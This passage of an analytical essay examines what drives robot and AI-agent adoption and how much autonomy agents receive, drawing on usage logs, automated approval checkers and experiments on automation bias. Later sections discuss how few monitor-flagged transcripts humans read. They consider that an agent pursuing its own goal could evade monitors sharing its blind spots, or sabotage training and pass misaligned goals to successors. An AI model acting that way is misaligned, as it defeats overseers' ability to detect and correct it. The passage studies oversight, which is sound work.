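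Governments can also raise labour costs directly by increasing the minimum wage. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, used American records on factories and their robot imports from 1992 to 2021 to compare similar firms on either side of state borders, where the minimum wage differs. A 10 percent higher minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8 percent relative to the average. If 5 in 100 factories would otherwise have bought robots, the increase would raise that to about 5.4 in 100.

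Fortune (2026) describes similar findings from China and Germany. The evidence is less clear for Turkey, which raised its minimum wage by 33.5 percent in 2016. Aytun, Akgündüz and Cilasun found no significant effect on robot adoption overall, although Fortune reports that medium and large firms did respond. That would match Nguyen's finding that large firms account for most of the effect of ageing. It also suggests that a small firm may keep paying higher wages for a long time because it can't afford to automate.

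### From robots to AI agents

Acemoglu and Restrepo write that economists have done little research on the automation of work outside production, which is the work that most AI agents do. In their model, if ageing makes older workers more plentiful and those workers do support jobs, it lowers the cost of those jobs and weakens the case for automating them. Taken literally, this would make an ageing country quicker to buy welding robots and slower to hand insurance claims to an AI agent. Ageing also had no effect on the adoption of computers, which is consistent with this prediction.

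I wouldn't take the model too literally, because office workers also retire, and a country can run short of accountants as well as welders. But it does mean that the relevant measure is how hard it is to replace the particular people who make a decision, not the national average age.

AI agents also differ from industrial robots in price. Acemoglu and Restrepo put the cost of an industrial robot at $50,000 to $120,000, so a factory needs fairly high wages to justify one. Suppose an AI agent can process an insurance claim for 20 cents, and a clerk handles six an hour. The labour cost per claim is $7.50 in Zurich, at $45 an hour, and 50 cents in Manila, at $3 an hour. The agent is cheaper in both cities, so comparing the labour cost per claim (W/A) with the price of the machine no longer distinguishes between them.

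Wages would still affect which insurers adopt the agent first, because they also have to pay to set it up. If connecting it to the company's systems costs $100,000, the Zurich insurer recovers the money after about 14,000 claims and the Manila insurer after about 330,000. A large insurer in Manila might therefore adopt the agent before a small one in Zurich. This suggests firm size will matter about as much as country, at least while setup remains expensive. Setup could become cheap quickly, since AI agents can do much of the programming themselves.

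### Adopting a tool and letting it decide

All these studies count a firm as an adopter once it uses the machine, without recording whether a person still approves what the machine does. This hardly matters for a welding robot, because nobody signs off each weld. But with AI agents, an insurer whose clerk reads the agent's drafts would count the same as one that pays claims without anyone looking at them.

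Some of the firms in Nguyen's data had not only adopted automation but let it make decisions without prior approval. A Romanian company reported that an operator used to watch over the mounting of electronic components, and that software now controls the mounting and checks whether the assembly is correct. A faulty circuit board is usually easy to replace, however. Most of the firms' answers are too short to tell whether their machines make decisions in this way.

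A firm adopts an agent if it is cheaper than the person who does the work, but whether the firm then drops human approval of the agent's decisions depends on the break-even calculation in the first section. The good reviewer in that example is worth keeping at any wage below $135 an hour, which is far more than a claims clerk earns in any country. If an automated checker screens the decisions first, the same reviewer is worth keeping only below $15 an hour.

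High wages therefore make little difference to how much autonomy firms give AI agents when mistakes are expensive and reviewers are good at catching them. Wages matter when a review is worth about as much as it costs. So I expect the ageing and wage studies to predict fairly well where firms use AI agents for routine work, and less well where firms let them make the highest-stakes decisions.

Acemoglu and Restrepo measured a slow response to ageing over two decades, in machines that last 12 years, whereas companies can replace the model behind an AI agent in an afternoon. A country's age structure barely changes in two years, so it can't explain why agents get permission in one year and not in another.

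### Japan

Japan is the obvious place to test whether scarce labour leads to early use of AI. Its working-age population has fallen from about 87 million in 1995 to about 74 million, and in 2025 Japanese companies reported their worst labour shortages since the early 1990s. The Recruit Works Institute, a Japanese research group, has projected that Japan could be short of 11 million workers by 2040. Japan also has one of the highest robot densities in the world. If scarce labour were enough, Japan should have been among the first countries to use AI at work.

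Japan was slow to adopt generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. In a survey that its communications ministry published in 2025, about 27 percent of people in Japan had ever used it, compared with about 59 percent in Germany, 69 percent in the United States and 81 percent in China. Around 55 percent of Japanese companies used it for at least some of their work, compared with about 90 percent or more in the other three countries. Use has grown since, so these figures don't show Japan's position at the end of 2026.

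People who had not used it mostly told the ministry that they had no need for it or didn't know how to use it. Younger people used it much more than older people, which suggests that ageing could slow the spread of AI by leaving fewer people keen to try it. Ageing can't be the main explanation, though, because Germany also has an old population and its figure was more than twice as high.

Other explanations concern how Japanese companies work:

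- Many of them rely on outside contractors for their computer systems, some of which are decades old, so there may be nobody on the staff who can connect an AI agent to them.
- Large employers rarely dismiss permanent staff, so a tool that does half of somebody's job may not save any wages.
- In many firms a proposal circulates among several managers, each of whom has to approve it. This custom may not stop a firm from buying an AI system, but it fits badly with letting one act alone.

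I think the kind of shortage explains more than any of these. Japan's public job centres have fewer than one vacancy for each person looking for clerical work, but about four for each person looking for work in nursing care and several in construction. Japan is short of people who lift, drive and build. The AI systems available in 2024 mostly wrote text, which Japan already had plenty of office workers to do. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model would predict this pattern, and it makes Japan's many robots and low use of AI much less contradictory than they look.

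Japan's shortage of workers may still lead it to adopt AI. The share of Japanese people who had used generative AI roughly tripled in one year, from 9 to 27 percent, and in 2025 the government passed a law meant mainly to promote AI. More importantly, AI is moving into jobs where Japan is short of workers. Since April 2024 a legal limit on overtime has reduced the hours truck drivers can work, and companies have been testing driverless trucks on the motorway between Tokyo and Nagoya.

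An office worker can save time with an AI system while still approving everything it produces, but a truck that needs a person in the cab to approve its decisions saves almost no labour, because each load still needs its own driver. A haulage company short of drivers therefore gains little from the technology until trucks can operate without that approval. Japan could be slow to use AI in its offices and still be among the first countries to let AI drive trucks.

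But needing a machine doesn't guarantee that one will arrive in time, as lettuce growers found in 1965. Kongo, a bus company near Osaka, couldn't find enough drivers and closed all its routes in December 2023.

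## Records of how much autonomy AI agents have now

Companies that sell AI agents have better records of who approves what than the studies of robots and ageing had, because their systems log each action an agent takes and often whether someone approved it first. Most of the evidence below comes from Anthropic's published analyses of its own logs. People who use agents from OpenAI, Google or Chinese developers may behave differently.

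### What agents do, and whether anyone is involved

An agent acts through tool calls, each a request to run a piece of software, for example to edit a file, search a database or send an email. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that other companies' agents had made using Anthropic's models. Privacy rules stopped the researchers from reading the calls, so Claude rated each one from 1 to 10 for risk and for how independently the agent was working. It also judged from the surrounding text whether a person was involved.

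Software development accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. About 73 percent of all the calls appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The test in the first section depends on how often agents take irreversible actions with nobody involved, and the study doesn't report that. If irreversibility and human involvement were unrelated, about 0.2 percent of calls would qualify, or roughly 2,200 of the sample. The real number could be lower, since developers have more reason to supervise an agent that can do lasting damage. It could also be higher, because 73 percent is an upper limit on the share of calls with a person involved. Where the researchers could check by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no person involved but sometimes wrong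 when it found one.

Irreversible actions are not always consequential. Nobody can recall an email, but most emails do little harm. A wrong entry in a patient's medication record is easy to correct, but the patient may take the drug before anyone corrects it.

Tool calls are also a poor unit for counting decisions. A coding agent may make 200 calls to fix one bug, while an agent that refuses an insurance claim may need only one. The sample therefore gives programming too much weight, and a few thousand refused claims would barely show up in it.

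Claude sorted similar calls into groups, and few groups scored high on both risk and independence. Agents that moved reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 4.8 for risk but only 2.9 for independence. Agents that traded cryptocurrency scored 7.7 for independence but 2.2 for risk, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. The riskiest group, in which agents hid code that would steal access keys, scored 6 for risk and 8 for independence. Anthropic believes many calls like these were security tests.

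People were less involved in more complex tasks. Claude detected human involvement in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as changing a line of code, and in 67 percent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step of a thousand-step job takes too long, so people tend to stop doing so first on long jobs, which are also the hardest to check afterwards.

### Agents had less permission than they could use

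Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for users with about 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns versus 5 percent for new users. A turn lasts from the user's instruction until Claude stops. Anthropic explains that new users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something looks wrong. Experienced users are still supervising Claude, but each action takes effect before anyone approves it.

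Selection may explain part of the rise. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the following February must have averaged about five a day. These people may have trusted the tool more than most from the start, and some people who distrusted it had probably stopped using it.

Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, partly because the longest turns grew steadily. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. This length did not jump when new models came out, which suggests that users' willingness to grant autonomy was changing as well as the models' ability. Inside Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions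 per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Anthropic also compared these turns with an estimate by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR found that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, about half the time, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is loose. Five hours is how long a person would need, and the model might do the same work in 45 minutes. A 50 percent success rate is also too low for most unattended work.

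The larger problem is that "handling" a task in the February study means finishing it. An agent can finish a task and still cause harm along the way, for example by deleting files it wrongly thinks nobody needs. The study is decent evidence that people could have saved time by giving agents more permission, but it doesn't show that doing so would have been safe for consequential decisions.

More recent data show how much the autonomy AI agents get depends on the product. For the latest edition of its Economic Index, which uses data from spring 2026, Anthropic had a model rate how much each session left to Claude's judgement, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than sessions in Anthropic's chat and office products. About two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more within the same kinds of task. A typical blog post, for example, took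 13 rounds of conversation in the chat and office products but only one instruction in Claude Code. The gap was still 0.26 points when the products ran the same model, so the model's ability can't explain that difference. People who choose Claude Code may simply like to delegate.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it. Over that period, the share of sessions spent mainly on running software, such as deploying or configuring it, grew from 14 to 21 percent. That work carries more risk than writing a draft, because a mistake in a live system affects other people immediately. The study excluded sessions with no person present, which Anthropic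 says are a substantial share of use, so it probably understates how much the agent decides.

The gap between what AI agents could do and what they were allowed to do at the end of 2026 is hard to estimate. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI models' abilities were also getting harder to measure.

### An automated check replaces approval

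Until August 2026, Claude Code users had to opt out of approving the agent's actions. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts off. In June, about 5 percent of command-line users had a rule that let the agent run any command, and another 43 percent had rules that let it run any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

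Users who still saw the prompts approved 97 percent of them. Careful reviewers would also approve most commands, since most are harmless. But the same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for whole pieces of work. They seem to have used their judgement on the plans and approved the individual steps with little thought.

On 14 August, Claude Code's default changed from asking the user for approval to using an automated checker. This removed prior approval for people who had been approving each command, but added a check for people with very broad permission rules, because those rules don't apply when the checker is on. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

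On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the same default would reach most of its other Claude apps the following week, extending it beyond programming. Companies on Enterprise plans kept the old arrangement at first, and Anthropic promised to email their administrators before changing it. Some large users had already switched, including Garner Health, an American company that set the checker as the default for all 550 of its employees. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode in which an automated reviewer takes the place of the user.

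Anthropic was more cautious a few months earlier, when the checker was only a research preview. The company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* advised people to use the checker in isolated environments, where a mistake can't reach anything important. Anthropic then improved the checker, partly by testing it against attacks that outside researchers had designed.

Anthropic's main evidence for the change was that its checker caught far more dangerous commands than paid human testers did. Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the checker. However, users chose which mode to work in, and the comparison covered only flagged sessions, so the two groups may have differed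 in other ways.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It reports that teams using the checker complete about 25 percent more code changes, and customers who pay by usage will pay more if agents run for hours without stopping. Anthropic is therefore not an ideal judge of whether people should stop approving each step, but that is no reason to dismiss its figures, some of which are unflattering to its old product.

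The new default also makes later usage figures harder to interpret. Under the old default, a session without any approval usually meant someone had chosen to turn approval off. In December 2026, a user whose agent runs without approval may never have thought about the setting.

### Inside the AI laboratories

The companies that build AI agents have given them more autonomy than anyone else has. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) was written for Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, and collects much of the public evidence. It distinguishes between handing agents the work of AI research, the review of that work, and the decisions about what to research and release.

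By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its own software. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, used a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. On the second-highest level, called "AI leads", the agent does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. No category of work had reached full autonomy.

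According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on these figures, Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude investigate how people did each one. A separate copy of Claude then assigned the levels. Claude was therefore rating how much of the work Claude did, and its ratings could be too high or too low. An error of a few points wouldn't change the overall picture, since the figure rose more than 25-fold in six months.

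Automated monitors also do much of the review of AI agents' work. At Anthropic, one monitor can block an agent's action before it happens. In August it checked more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. Other monitors read transcripts, the full records of what agents did, after the work is over. They flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of those.

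Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, but it says the monitors flag one or two in every thousand. Since they flag 100,000 a week, the agents produce roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore read one transcript in every one to two million, and one in every 2,000 of those that the monitors flag.

If reading a transcript takes ten minutes, reading all of them would take at least 200,000 full-time reviewers, which is impossible. Reading only the flagged ones would take about 420, which a large company could manage. Anthropic chose the number 50, and it may be right that 420 reviewers would be a waste of money, because most flags are probably false alarms and other AI systems filter and summarise them before a person sees any.

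If an agent pursued a goal of its own in one transcript in a million, that would be 50 to 100 cases a week. Whether anybody saw one would depend almost entirely on how highly the monitors ranked it. The monitors are AI models too, so they may have the same blind spots as the agents they watch. Aviation regulators refused to accept such a shared weakness in automatic landing systems. Pistillo and colleagues add that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a test of how well its human reviewers judge the cases they receive.

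The calculation covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform and counts only dedicated safety review, though engineers also read some of what their own agents produce as they work. Pistillo and colleagues' summary that people review less than 0.01 percent of agent activity is fair for safety review but understates how much people read overall. OpenAI's reports imply that it passed between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding sessions to people, a much larger share than at Anthropic, though the two companies count different things.

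People still make most decisions. They set the general direction of research, and senior staff and safety committees decide whether to release a model. The early signs of change are mostly in the choice of experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which agents designed every experiment and a person set only the direction. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes another internal test, in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026.

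There is strong pressure to give AI agents more autonomy. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for a person. In a 100-minute session with 80 minutes of waiting, a model ten times as fast would cut the total to 82 minutes, whereas removing the waits would cut it to 20. The real gain would be smaller, because some of the waiting is probably due to people being at lunch or busy with another agent. Still, as models get faster, waiting for people takes up a larger share of each session. Anthropic has told investors that it is considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions", but it hasn't said which ones.

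The laboratories meet all four conditions from the first section. Their engineers are expensive and scarce, and no regulator has to approve what agents do on a company's own computers. Most mistakes in code are quick to find and undo, and people outside the company would bear much of the harm if an agent secretly damaged the training or safety testing of a new model. Pistillo and colleagues worry most about such sabotage, because a misaligned agent could pass its goals on to its successors.

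Outsiders can verify little of this. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says public evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

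### Organisations outside the laboratories

Most other organisations appear to give agents much less authority. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners, in fields from banking to defence, in March and April 2026 for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. At a company that makes crew-planning software for airlines, AI generated 22 percent of production code, about a quarter of Anthropic's share. A practitioner at a global software-services firm compared the technology to "a genius junior engineer" who needs constant checking. An architect of driver-assistance systems was aiming for no more than one failure in 100 million hours of operation.

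In one national ministry, 94 percent of staff used generative AI every day while officials were still writing the rules for it. That doesn't show that AI decides anything there. Bosch and colleagues chose their interviewees for variety, so the interviews can't show how common such arrangements are.

### AI use by country

People in richer countries use AI more. In September 2025, Anthropic compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. Israel's share of use was about seven times its share of population, Singapore's about 4.6 times, India's about a quarter, and Nigeria's about a fifth. Across countries, 1 percent higher income per person went with about 0.7 percent more use per person, so people in a country twice as rich as another would use Claude roughly 60 percent more.

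Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, which leaves a serious gap in records of Claude use. In the Japanese government survey described in the previous section, people in China were more likely to have used generative AI than people in the United States.

Sources outside Anthropic show a similar link with income, but they don't put the United States first. Microsoft estimates AI use from data on its own software, adjusted for each country's devices and internet access. For the second half of 2025, it estimated that about 64 percent of working-age people used generative AI in the United Arab Emirates, 61 percent in Singapore and 28 percent in the United States. The average was about 25 percent in the richer countries it calls the Global North and 14 percent elsewhere.

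Official statistics on firms are more useful here because they don't come from a company that sells AI. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025. The share was 42 percent in Denmark and about 5 percent in Romania. Italy has the oldest population in the EU, but its share was about 16 percent, below the average. This suggests that ageing isn't the main cause of AI use, though one country can't settle the question. Differences in income fit these figures better.

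According to Anthropic, people in lower-income countries tend to use Claude in more automated ways, handing over tasks with little further input, even after adjusting for the kinds of task they do. People in richer countries also gave a lower estimate of the share of their work that AI could do, by about 10 percentage points.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the argument that firms drop approval first where labour is expensive, because people can hand over a task and still approve the result. A student in Lagos who asks for a finished essay can still read it before submitting it. Countries also differ much more in how much they use AI than in how they use it. Suppose a rich country uses Claude four times as much as its population would predict and automates 45 percent of that use, while a poor one uses it 0.3 times as much as predicted and automates 60 percent. The rich country still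 has ten times as much automated use per person.

Businesses delegate more than individuals do. Anthropic's September 2025 report found that 77 percent of the business traffic it sampled was automated, mostly with the whole task handed over, and about 12 percent was collaborative. In Anthropic's own app, about half of conversations were automated. These figures are compatible with the February study, which found a person involved in up to 73 percent of tool calls, because a company's software can send Claude a complete task without any conversation and an employee can still check the result before anything happens. The 77 percent therefore measures delegated work, and the share of decisions that take effect without approval must be smaller.

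National figures also record where the user is, but an agent's decisions may take effect in another country. A team at Adobe uses agents and an automated checker to keep the prices and promotions on its website correct in more than 90 countries. Engineers still review the finished pages. If Adobe dropped that review, shoppers in all of those countries, including ones where hardly anyone uses AI, would see prices that no person had approved.

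## Experiments on how people supervise and delegate to machines

Having a person approve a machine's actions in advance is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches enough harmful errors, and usage records rarely show how many the reviewer missed. Experimenters can count the misses because they plant the errors themselves. They can also vary how people hand work to a machine and see what changes.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

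In 2026 Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment where an agent asked permission for each command. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the vendor was measuring.

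Of 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the dangerous command. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests, while the checker's block rate stayed flat.

Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing people who saw it early with people who saw it late. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show it. Testers who clicked quickly would have reached their fiftieth request sooner, so some of the decline may reflect which testers got that far.

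The testers added almost nothing to the checker. It blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands it missed. That is about 5 percent, well below the testers' overall rate, so the commands the checker missed seem to have been harder for people too.

In real use, people rejected 39 percent of Claude Code's plans, a much higher rate than for its individual requests. Users see a plan once, in ordinary language, before any work has started, and they usually have an opinion about it. Some rejections are probably changes of mind, so the rate does not measure how often users catch errors.

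*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support for checking plans. In the study, 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four arrangements. Agents took fewer problematic actions when supervision centred on a plan, but people did not get as much better at stopping such actions once they were visible. In the break-even rule, plans therefore seem to lower the error rate more than they raise the catch rate. In *When Should Users Check?* (2026), 81 percent of 48 participants preferred checks at chosen points during a task to a single check at the end, and participants finished about 14 percent faster with the intermediate checks.

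The experiment is stronger evidence than Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. That comparison found serious unrequested harm (at least 7 out of 10, such as deleting rows from a live database) in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the checker. But the safety systems may flag one kind of session more readily than the other, and Anthropic's article doesn't give the flagging rates. If they flagged 1 in 100 manual sessions and 3 in 100 with the checker, serious harm would have occurred in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 with the checker, reversing the ranking.

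### What a weak reviewer is worth

In the first section's example, one harmful error in 10,000 decisions cost an average of $5 per decision without review. The measured catch rates give these values:

| Who reviews | Share of harmful errors caught | Value of a review | Harm left per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester after 50 or more requests | 5% | $0.25 | $4.75 |
| Tester, average | 13.6% | $0.68 | $4.32 |
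| Tester early in a session | 17% | $0.85 | $4.15 |
| Automated checker | 89% | $4.45 | $0.55 |
| Checker and tester together | 89.6% | $4.48 | $0.52 |

None of the testers' reviews is worth the dollar that two minutes of a clerk's time costs at $30 an hour. But clicking yes without reading takes only five seconds, which costs about 4 cents. That click provides 68 cents of protection, so it is well worth the cost if the work doesn't have to wait long for it. Once the checker is in place, the same click adds about 3 cents of protection, less than it costs.

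When review is weak, managers can easily give up the approval step, since dropping the average tester loses only 68 cents of protection per decision. The other $4.32 of harm occurred even with the review. The review's low value is evidence that the reviewer is weak, and the agent may be as dangerous as before.

Weak review also makes the agent look safer than it is. In 100,000 decisions the agent would make about ten harmful errors, and reviewers who performed like the average tester would catch one or two. A manager who judged the agent by how many of its requests reviewers refused would estimate an error rate about seven times too low, and could cite months with almost no refusals as a reason to stop requiring approval.

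On these numbers, replacing a weak reviewer with a good checker improves safety by almost $4 per decision, while dropping the reviewer and installing nothing reduces it slightly. Both changes give the agent autonomy, and outsiders may not be able to tell which one a firm has made. The 89 percent figure comes from plainly dangerous commands, so an insurer couldn't assume that a checker would catch the same share of wrongly refused claims.

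### Programmers outside Anthropic's test

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, its testers had no project of their own at stake, and they did only one kind of task. Independent studies can test each of these objections.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each worked on six small programming tasks with an agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a mistake that the supplied checks did not detect. Participants were warned that those checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 percent. In 79 percent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

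The 39 percent rate is nearly three times that of Anthropic's testers, but the tasks differed. These participants reviewed a finished piece of code and had time to run it, while the testers answered a string of requests. At 39 percent, a review would be worth $1.95, enough to justify a dollar's work. But participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the mistake and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra five minutes went into the repair. A careful review that took five minutes would cost $2.50 and would have to catch half of all errors to pay for itself.

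Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the mistakes and beginners fixed 17 percent, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Feedback may help too. Between the two rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done, and the share of mistakes they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent, though practice could explain part of the increase. The effect of seeing one failure seems to fade quickly. When a hidden mistake came straight after a task that had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases, but when a correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. These samples are tiny, but a reviewer who sees mostly good work may soon stop looking hard.

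People reviewing AI agents' code for real projects also became more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed such code for public software projects during 2025. The approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4 percent in the latest, and written comments per review fell by 22 percent. The latest tenth probably comes mostly from the few people who reviewed a great deal. A fairer comparison splits each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, and approval rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half to 36.8 percent in the later one. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months.

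Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show what caused the extra trust, since the agents may have improved and earned it. Anthropic's finding that people refuse less often as they receive more requests needs independent confirmation. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a November study of developers, still lists it as a hypothesis to test.

### Doctors, soldiers and officials

Automation bias, which may have misled the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, also appears outside programming. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. Half of the doctors were given advice that contained deliberate errors on three of the cases. They scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9 percent for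 the others. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent chose to consult the system.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment that found a larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

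Rarer errors might make people less vigilant. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an earlier review which found that people made more oversight mistakes with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. If so, reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as the agent improves. If an agent makes a tenth as many errors and its reviewer catches half as large a share of them, a review is a twentieth as valuable. Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work.

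The objection about people's own work has support. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the tasks. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find bias among such experts found much weaker evidence of it. The radiologists are an exception, but Anthropic's 13.6 percent is probably near the low end of what attentive professionals would achieve on work they care about.

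Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, to classify pictures of aircraft as friendly or hostile within seconds, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. They compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries. The cadets switched to the algorithm's wrong advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. Both groups rejected its correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. Military training might explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often, but they also took the test in 2025, when people knew more about AI than they did in 2022, when the public took it.

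Rejecting correct advice is costly because correct decisions far outnumber errors. Suppose the agent is wrong once in 10,000 decisions and the reviewer overturns 1 percent of the correct ones. The reviewer then wrongly overturns about 100 decisions for each error the agent makes. If each wrongful reversal costs $100 in delay and repeated work, the reviewer's mistakes cost about $1 per decision, more than the 68 cents that the average tester's vigilance is worth.

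Officials don't seem to defer to machines more than to people. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, tested Dutch citizens and then 1,345 civil servants, and found that neither group followed an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's. The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the childcare benefits system, which may have made them warier than usual.

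In some offices, people assign work better than an algorithm does. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, ran a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency in which either managers or an algorithm assigned cases to analysts. Using the algorithm reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. Suggested completion dates, which left people in charge, raised it by about 4 points.

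### When people hand decisions over

People distrust algorithms at least as often as they trust them too much. Medical Economics, an American trade magazine, reports that roughly 75 percent of studies found algorithm aversion, in which people tend to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The effect was strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026), a study of transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, found that they disregarded risk scores in the middle of the range.

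Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment. The users said they handed work over with little checking when they were short of time, when little was at stake and when the system had done well before. Some had chosen to stop checking. Others noticed they had stopped only when something went wrong, such as a citation to an article that didn't exist.

If experts resist algorithms most, AI agents may gain autonomy later over decisions that experts control themselves, such as a hospital doctor's treatment choices. A claims clerk may distrust the software as much as a doctor does, but the clerk's managers decide whether the software needs the clerk's approval.

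### Cheating through a machine

Delegation can also change what people are willing to do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked participants to report ten private die rolls for a cent per point, so anyone could earn more by lying. About 95 percent of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Others had to pass the reporting to a machine, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

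- About 75 percent were honest when they had to write down which number the machine should report for each roll.
- About 50 percent were honest when they chose a set of examples for it to learn from.
- About 15 percent were honest when they set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

The researchers assigned people to these methods at random, so the method itself caused the difference. They attribute this to vague instructions, which let people profit from a lie without asking for one. The dial may exaggerate the effect, because five of its seven settings lay between the extremes, and an undecided person who chose the middle would presumably count as a partial cheat. In a second experiment, participants could choose whether to delegate, and about half did, whichever method they were offered.

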